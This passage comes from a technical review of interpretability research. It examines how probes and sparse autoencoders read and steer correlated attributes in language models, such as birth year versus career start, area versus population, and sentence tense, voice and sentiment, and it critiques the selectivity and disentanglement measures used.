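Some overlap is inevitable when attributes are correlated, so they also computed partial correlations. Let *p* be a probe's reading, *a* the attribute of interest and *b* the correlated attribute to control for:

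r(*p*, *a* | *b*) = [r(*p*, *a*) − r(*p*, *b*) r(*a*, *b*)] / √[(1 − r(*p*, *b*)²)(1 − r(*a*, *b*)²)]

**Fidelity** measures how well a probe tracks the attribute it was trained on, after controlling for the other one. **Contamination** measures how well the same probe tracks the other attribute on prompts about that attribute, after controlling for the one it was trained on. For Llama 3.1 8B, the results were roughly these:

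| Probe trained on | Other attribute | Fidelity | Contamination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Birth year | Start of career | Peaks above 0.3 | Below 0.2 |
| Start of career | Birth year | Below 0.2 | Above 0.4 |
| Population | Area | Above 0.7 | Below 0.3 |
| Area | Population | Below 0.6 | Above 0.4 |

The career-start probe therefore responds more to when someone was born than to when they started work. It predicted birth year better than the birth-year probe. Takagi and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't clearly separate the two years and encodes birth year more strongly, and that it likewise encodes population more strongly than area.

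The differences for people are smaller than the partial correlations make them look. Suppose a birth-year probe's readings correlate at 0.90 with both birth year and start of career, and the two years correlate at 0.98 with each other. Fidelity and contamination are then both 0.21. If the readings' correlation with birth year were 0.91 instead, fidelity would rise to 0.32 and contamination would fall to 0.10. A difference of 0.01 in the ordinary correlation can therefore produce a gap like the one in the first row.

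The career-start probe may also have succeeded because the two probes were fitted to different samples. The birth years in Heinzerling and Inui's data include those of fictional characters and run from 3760 BC to AD 2468. A few extreme years can greatly shift a covariance direction, but the test used rank correlations, which give those years no more weight than others. Fitting both probes to the same people would remove this possibility.

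Takagi and colleagues also compared prompts that ask for an attribute, such as "What is the area of Texas?", with the bare name "Texas":

| Model and prompt | Correlation with the trained attribute | Correlation with other attributes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B, question | 0.818 | 0.251 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, name only | 0.736 | 0.206 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, question | 0.766 | 0.207 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, name only | 0.728 | 0.190 |

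Adding the question to the prompt mainly makes the trained attribute easier to read. The correlations with other attributes also rise slightly, but the change means little because they vary so much between pairs (a standard deviation of about 0.2). Most of the overlap already appears when the prompt contains only the name, so the question can't be its main cause.

In another experiment, the prompt began with up to eight worked examples about other entities. The probe's prediction for the final entity shifted towards the average of the example answers, even after controlling for the true answer. The signal the probe reads is therefore not specific to the entity's own value.

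### Shared subspaces, or only shared covariance?

PLS would find overlapping directions for a person's birth year, death year and start of career even if the model stored them in orthogonal directions. With the Wikidata rank correlations, the earlier formula for orthogonal attributes, 2ρ/(1 + ρ²), gives a cosine of 0.9998 between the PLS directions for birth year and start of career, and 0.86 between those for area and population.

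One attribute can also dominate another without sharing a subspace with it. Suppose a model writes area along (1, 0) and population twice as strongly along (0, 1), and the two have a correlation of 0.574, as in Wikidata. The covariance direction for area is then (1, 1.15). Readings along it correlate at 0.78 with area and 0.96 with population, so the area probe tracks population more closely than area. Readings along the covariance direction for population correlate at 0.99 with population and 0.66 with area.

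This toy model reproduces the asymmetry that Takagi and colleagues found. It also reproduces their finding that some correlations in the probes' readings exceed those in the data, which they take as a sign that the language model exaggerates real relations. Their probes use more than one component, which should reduce the effect, but some of it would remain because of noise in the activations. The probing results are therefore good evidence that some attributes are encoded more strongly than others, but weak evidence that correlated attributes share a subspace.

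Covariance can't explain overlap between people and places, because no entity in the data has both a birth year and an elevation. Takagi and colleagues found moderate correlations of this kind in the Llama models, though they varied between models. These correlations and the effect of population edits on birth years are the best evidence for a generic number subspace. Takagi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not identify a single subspace that represents arbitrary numeric attributes.

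### Nobel laureates

RAVEL includes birth year and award year among its attributes of Nobel laureates, and MDAS, unlike PLS, explicitly tries to separate them. The other attributes are country of birth, field and gender. Huang and colleagues tested 600 laureates at layer 7 of Llama-2-7B. On people not used in training, swapping the MDAS award-year subspace produced the source person's award year in only 4.0% of cases, and swapping the birth-year subspace produced the source person's birth year in 2.0%. The Iso scores were 83.6 for award year and 85.2 for birth year. By comparison, the Cause scores for gender and field were 78.0 and 58.0.

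The experiment found no subspace that transfers either year, so it doesn't show whether the two years are entangled in one subspace or have separate ones. If they shared a subspace, swapping it would carry both years over to the other person, as DAS did with latitude and longitude. Here, almost nothing carried over, even without the isolation requirement. Plain DAS scored 5.0 for award year and 2.3 for birth year.

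There are several possible reasons for the failure:

- **Memorised names.** With training laureates and new prompts, the MDAS scores rose to 27.4 and 12.3. Linear probes had the same problem more severely, with 100% accuracy on people they had seen but 8% for the award year and 1% for the birth year of new people. These probes treated each year as a separate category, so they couldn't use the fact that 1940 is close to 1941.
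- **The wrong place.** Even a PCA-based swap that disturbed about two thirds of the other answers gave the right birth year only 2.3% of the time. The model may not have the full year at this token and layer. Heinzerling and Inui edited several tokens and five layers.
- **Exact scoring.** RAVEL counts a year as correct only if it is exactly right, while PLS gets credit for being close.

The scoring alone could account for much of the gap between the two methods. An R² of 0.91 means the errors have a standard deviation 0.3 times that of the birth years. If laureates' birth years have a standard deviation of 35 years, the typical error is about 10 years, and if the errors are normally distributed, a prediction gives the exact year about 4% of the time. A subspace that carried birth year as accurately as PLS reads it could therefore appear to fail almost completely on RAVEL. Recording how far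 each answer moved towards the source person's year would show whether this happened.

### Comparing two people

A model may recall a birth year in one way and use it in another. El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, tested whether models rely on PLS directions to answer questions such as "Was Cristiano born prior to Messi?". With the best prompts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct correctly answered about 75% of the questions about births and deaths, but only 56% of those about latitude, compared with about 50% for guessing.

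They fitted five-component PLS models to the activations at the names, and R² exceeded 0.8 for birth year, death year and latitude. They then added a multiple of the first component at the last token of the second name and counted how many answers flipped. For birth and death years, this flipped clearly more answers than adding a random direction did. For latitude, the difference was small, perhaps because the model was already nearly guessing. The effect occurred only in roughly the first half of the layers. It also appeared for birth year in Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B.

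The random direction is a useful control, and the result makes it likely that comparisons depend on something these directions carry. But El-Shangiti and colleagues counted flips from "no" to "yes" and from "yes" to "no" together. An edit that makes Messi's birth year later should cause only flips from "no" to "yes". An edit that merely made the model more likely to say "yes" could do the same, so ruling that out would need a separate check, such as asking whether Cristiano was born *after* Messi.

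They also didn't apply the birth-year direction to questions about deaths. Doing so would probably flip those answers too, since the two covariance directions are likely to be almost identical. A more revealing test would use pairs in which the person born first died last, and search for an edit that reverses the answer about births but not the one about deaths.

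## Sentence properties whose correlation is set by the experimenter

Birth and death years are correlated in any large historical sample of people. Mueller and colleagues avoid this problem by generating sentences from grammar rules, which lets them choose the correlation between two properties. Each sentence is labelled for voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and about science.

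These properties belong to sentences rather than entities. A model can detect the present tense from the words alone, without recalling anything about the scientist. All 48 combinations of the four properties can occur, whereas some combinations of entity attributes are impossible, such as a city being in both Japan and Europe. The results therefore don't show how a model stores facts about an entity such as Paris. They do show how a correlated sample affects the probes and features that researchers fit to it, and whether a feature that responds to one property can be used to change only that property. Both questions also arise for the attributes of cities and people.

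### Changing the sample but not the model

Mueller and colleagues run more than 382,000 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences through Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B and record activations, mostly from the middle layer. In the main experiments, they vary the correlation between science and positive sentiment from 0 to 1. In a second series, they correlate the past tense with the passive voice.

If two yes-or-no properties each hold for half of the sentences, a correlation of ρ means that a fraction (1 + ρ)/2 of the sentences have both properties or neither. At a correlation of 0.5, for example, 75% of sentences are either both past tense and passive or neither. At 0.9, 95% are. At 1, all are, and no method can tell the two properties apart without further assumptions. The properties are always uncorrelated in the test sentences.

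The language model stays fixed, and only the sample used to train the probes and SAEs changes, as if someone had fitted a birth-year probe to several groups of people with different lifespans. This design therefore can't show what a model learns when two properties are correlated in its own training text, as birth and death years are.

The probes use the labels, unlike the SAEs. Mueller and colleagues train the standard type of SAE, called ReLU here, and three others. Top-K SAEs keep only the 128 largest feature values. SpADE computes a feature's value from the distance between the activation and a learned point. Sparse shift autoencoders (SSAEs) learn from the difference between the final-layer activations for two random sentences.

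### Reading the properties

The first measure, the mean correlation coefficient, measures how well a single feature tracks each property. For each value, such as "science", the experimenters find the feature that correlates with it most strongly in the training sentences. They measure that feature's correlation with the same value in the test sentences and average these correlations over all the properties. A perfect score is 1. For probes, they use the probe's output in place of the feature.

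This procedure can select the wrong feature when properties are correlated in the training sentences. Suppose one feature tracks positive sentiment perfectly and another tracks science with a correlation of 0.8. If science and positive sentiment correlate at 0.9 in the training sentences, the sentiment feature also correlates with science at 0.9, so the procedure selects it over the real science feature. In the test sentences, where science and sentiment are uncorrelated, the selected feature's correlation with science is 0.

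Probes scored much higher than any SAE. Their scores stayed roughly steady up to a training correlation of 0.5 and then fell. SpADE followed the same pattern at a lower level, while SSAE scores stayed steady until the correlation reached 1. When the correlated properties were past tense and passive voice, probe scores didn't drop sharply until 0.9, so 0.5 isn't a general threshold. But the years in a person's life have correlations of 0.96 and 0.98, and even supervised probes did badly on both pairs of properties at correlations that high. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which noise made regression probes tilt towards each other as the correlation rose.

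Two further measures describe how features and properties match up. The experimenters train a probe to predict each property from all of an SAE's features and record how important each feature is for each property. **Disentanglement** is 1 if every feature matters for only one property. With four properties, a feature that matters equally for two of them scores 0.5. **Completeness** is 1 if each property can be predicted from a single feature, and it falls as the predictions depend on more features.

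All the SAE types scored high on disentanglement and low on completeness. Most features responded to one property, but each property was spread over many features. For most SAE types, a probe's performance levelled off at about ten features, but for ReLU SAEs it had not levelled off even at 50.

The disentanglement scores may be too high, because an SAE has far more features than these sentences have properties. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) tested such measures on artificial codes with known structure. One code mixed all the underlying factors, yet its disentanglement score rose from about 0.42 to 0.80 as the number of features increased from 1.5 to 10 times the number of factors. They also prove that the mean correlation coefficient approaches 1 for a mixed code when the factors are highly correlated, but this matters less here because the test sentences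 have uncorrelated properties.

### Steering one property at a time

If most features respond to one property, steering a feature should change only that property. Mueller and colleagues expected this and tested it. They set one feature in the middle layer to five times its highest value in the training data, let the remaining layers run, and used probes on the final layer to measure how the probability of every property value had changed. (SSAEs are the exception on the layer, since they learn from the final one.)

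They used gradients to compute how strongly the final-layer probe's output depended on each feature, and steered the feature with the largest average contribution rather than the one that correlated best with the property. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) had found that features which detect a concept in the input are relatively ineffective at producing it in the output. Later work also supports this choice. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) removed single features from GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. Where the removal had an effect, gradients predicted its direction correctly in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for a linear probe.

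Two scores summarise the steering results:

- **Selectivity** is the change in the targeted value, divided by the sum of the changes in all values of the other properties.
- **Independence** is the change in a value when its own feature is steered, divided by the sum of the changes in that value when features for the other properties are steered.

Both use the absolute size of each change, so increases and decreases don't cancel out. The properties other than domain have seven values in total (two voices, two tenses and three sentiments). If steering the science feature changed all seven as much as it changed science, its selectivity would be 1/7, or 0.14. At a selectivity of 0.30, the side effects add up to 3.3 times the intended effect, so each of the seven values changes on average by a little under half as much as science does.

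Each cell gives the mean score at a training correlation of 0.1, then at 0.9:

| Score and model | ReLU | Top-K | SSAE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selectivity, Pythia | 0.30 / 0.30 | 0.27 / 0.30 | 0.33 / 0.62 |
| Selectivity, Gemma | 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.25 / 0.32 | 0.30 / 0.25 |
| Independence, Pythia | 0.31 / 0.30 | 0.29 / 0.36 | 0.28 / 0.42 |
| Independence, Gemma | 0.21 / 0.23 | 0.21 / 0.33 | 0.22 / 0.21 |

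Steering raised the targeted property, but it usually changed several others too. A few features were much more selective than the rest. The best selectivity score for each SAE in the table ranged from 0.61 to 2.74. At 2.74, the side effects totaled 36% of the intended effect.

Raising the training correlation from 0.1 to 0.9 lowered the mean in only three of the twelve comparisons. The side effects were just as large when the sample had almost no correlation, so correlations in the sample can't be their main cause.

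One of the paper's examples shows such a change in text. Without steering, Gemma-2-2B continues "Once upon a time," with a past-tense memory of buying a box of pencils when the writer's children were small. When Mueller and colleagues steer the science feature of a Top-K SAE trained on uncorrelated sentences, the model writes about a girl with a rare genetic disorder and explains in the present tense that her condition "is a birth defect". The domain changes as intended, but part of the text also changes tense, and the subject is grimmer. With an SAE trained on sentences where science and positive sentiment always went together, the same kind of edit produces a "brave little girl" with a heart condition. The word "brave" may be a trace of the positive sentiment, though one adjective is weak evidence.

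### Effects that add up

Mueller and colleagues also steered two features at once. They call two features disjoint if the joint effect equals the sum of the separate effects:

change from steering both = change from steering the first + change from steering the second

They measured these changes in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a probability p, and compared the predicted sums with the actual results. The features hardly interacted, with R² between 0.93 and 1.00 for every SAE type in both models, even at a training correlation of 0.9.

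Features can pass this test and still not be selective. Suppose the science feature writes along (1, 0) and the positive-sentiment feature along (0, 1), at a right angle. If *a* and *b* are the two coordinates, let later layers compute the log-odds of science as 3*a* + *b* and those of positive sentiment as 2*a* + 3*b*:

| Steered feature | Change in the vector | Change in science | Change in positive sentiment |
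| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Science | (1, 0) | 3 | 2 |
| Positive sentiment | (0, 1) | 1 | 3 |
| Both | (1, 1) | 4 | 5 |

The last row is exactly the sum of the first two, so the features are disjoint. But steering science also raises positive sentiment, by two thirds as much. This happens because later layers combine the two coordinates, as in the earlier example of a city's age and size. In the version published in July 2026, Mueller and colleagues conclude that showing two features operate in separate spaces is not enough to claim that either is selective.

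The conclusion is right, but the additive effects are weaker evidence of separate subspaces than they appear to be. If the sentiment feature in the example wrote along (0.8, 0.6), it would overlap heavily with the science feature. Steering it would raise science by 3 and positive sentiment by 3.4, and steering both features would raise them by 6 and 5.4, which are again the exact sums of the separate effects. Any two directions pass this test when the later layers respond linearly, so the R² values show that the effects don't interact but not whether the subspaces overlap.

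*Behavioral Couplings* (2026) directly tested whether the angle between steering directions matters. At each layer, it took a steering vector for one behaviour and subtracted the component along the direction for another. This made the altered vector exactly orthogonal to the other direction, but steering with it could still induce both behaviours.

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, steered seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, in four chat models and measured the effect on each of the other six. Over 1,176 measurements, the cosine between two behaviours' directions had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the side effect, so it weakly predicted whether the other behaviour would increase or decrease. The size of the cosine had almost no relation to the size of the side effect (0.04, which is consistent with chance), so even finding two directions orthogonal would have been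 poor evidence that the side effect was small.

### Where the side effects might come from

Raj's models have 7 to 8 billion parameters, so the weak link between angles and side effects isn't confined to very small models. The selectivity scores come only from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Mean selectivity was no better in Gemma for most SAE types, but two models from different families can't establish a trend with size.

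Steering strength is a more serious concern. Steering at five times a feature's highest value in the training data pushes the activations well outside their normal range. The final-layer probes read all four properties accurately in ordinary sentences, but they may not be reliable that far out. Because the scores add up absolute changes, any general disruption would also count as a side effect. Steering with random vectors of the same length would show how much of each score comes from disruption alone.

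Mueller and colleagues varied the steering strength for science and positive sentiment in Gemma. Steering one of these properties often left the other nearly unchanged, so the side effects are not inevitable. Raj used smaller edits, 20% of the length of a typical activation. The average side effect was about 3.6 percentage points at the worst depth and between 0.6 and 1.6 points at the others. Comparing these figures with the selectivity scores would also require the intended effects at the same strength.

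When the experimenters chose features by correlation instead of gradients, steering generally had much smaller effects and was slightly more selective, but it still changed unrelated properties.

Using only one feature may matter more, because if a property is spread over ten features, steering the top one is an incomplete edit and may take a large push to have a clear effect. A single feature's effect can also vary with the text. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* that removing one SAE feature from Gemma-2-2B rarely has a consistent effect across contexts, even for features tied to a city's country. A subspace trained to preserve the other properties, as MDAS does for cities, might be far more selective than any one feature. Mueller and colleagues attribute the side effects mainly to the SAEs, since separate probes can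 read each property without picking up the others. Poor selectivity here is therefore evidence against steering with single SAE features, but only weak evidence that the model can't change tense and sentiment separately.

Some of the side effects of steering may be reasonable. The grammar makes science and tense independent in the generated sentences, but both models learned from ordinary text, where scientific explanations are often in the present tense. When steering towards science also makes the present tense more likely, the cause may be this correlation in the training text, which no choice of sample for the SAE can remove.
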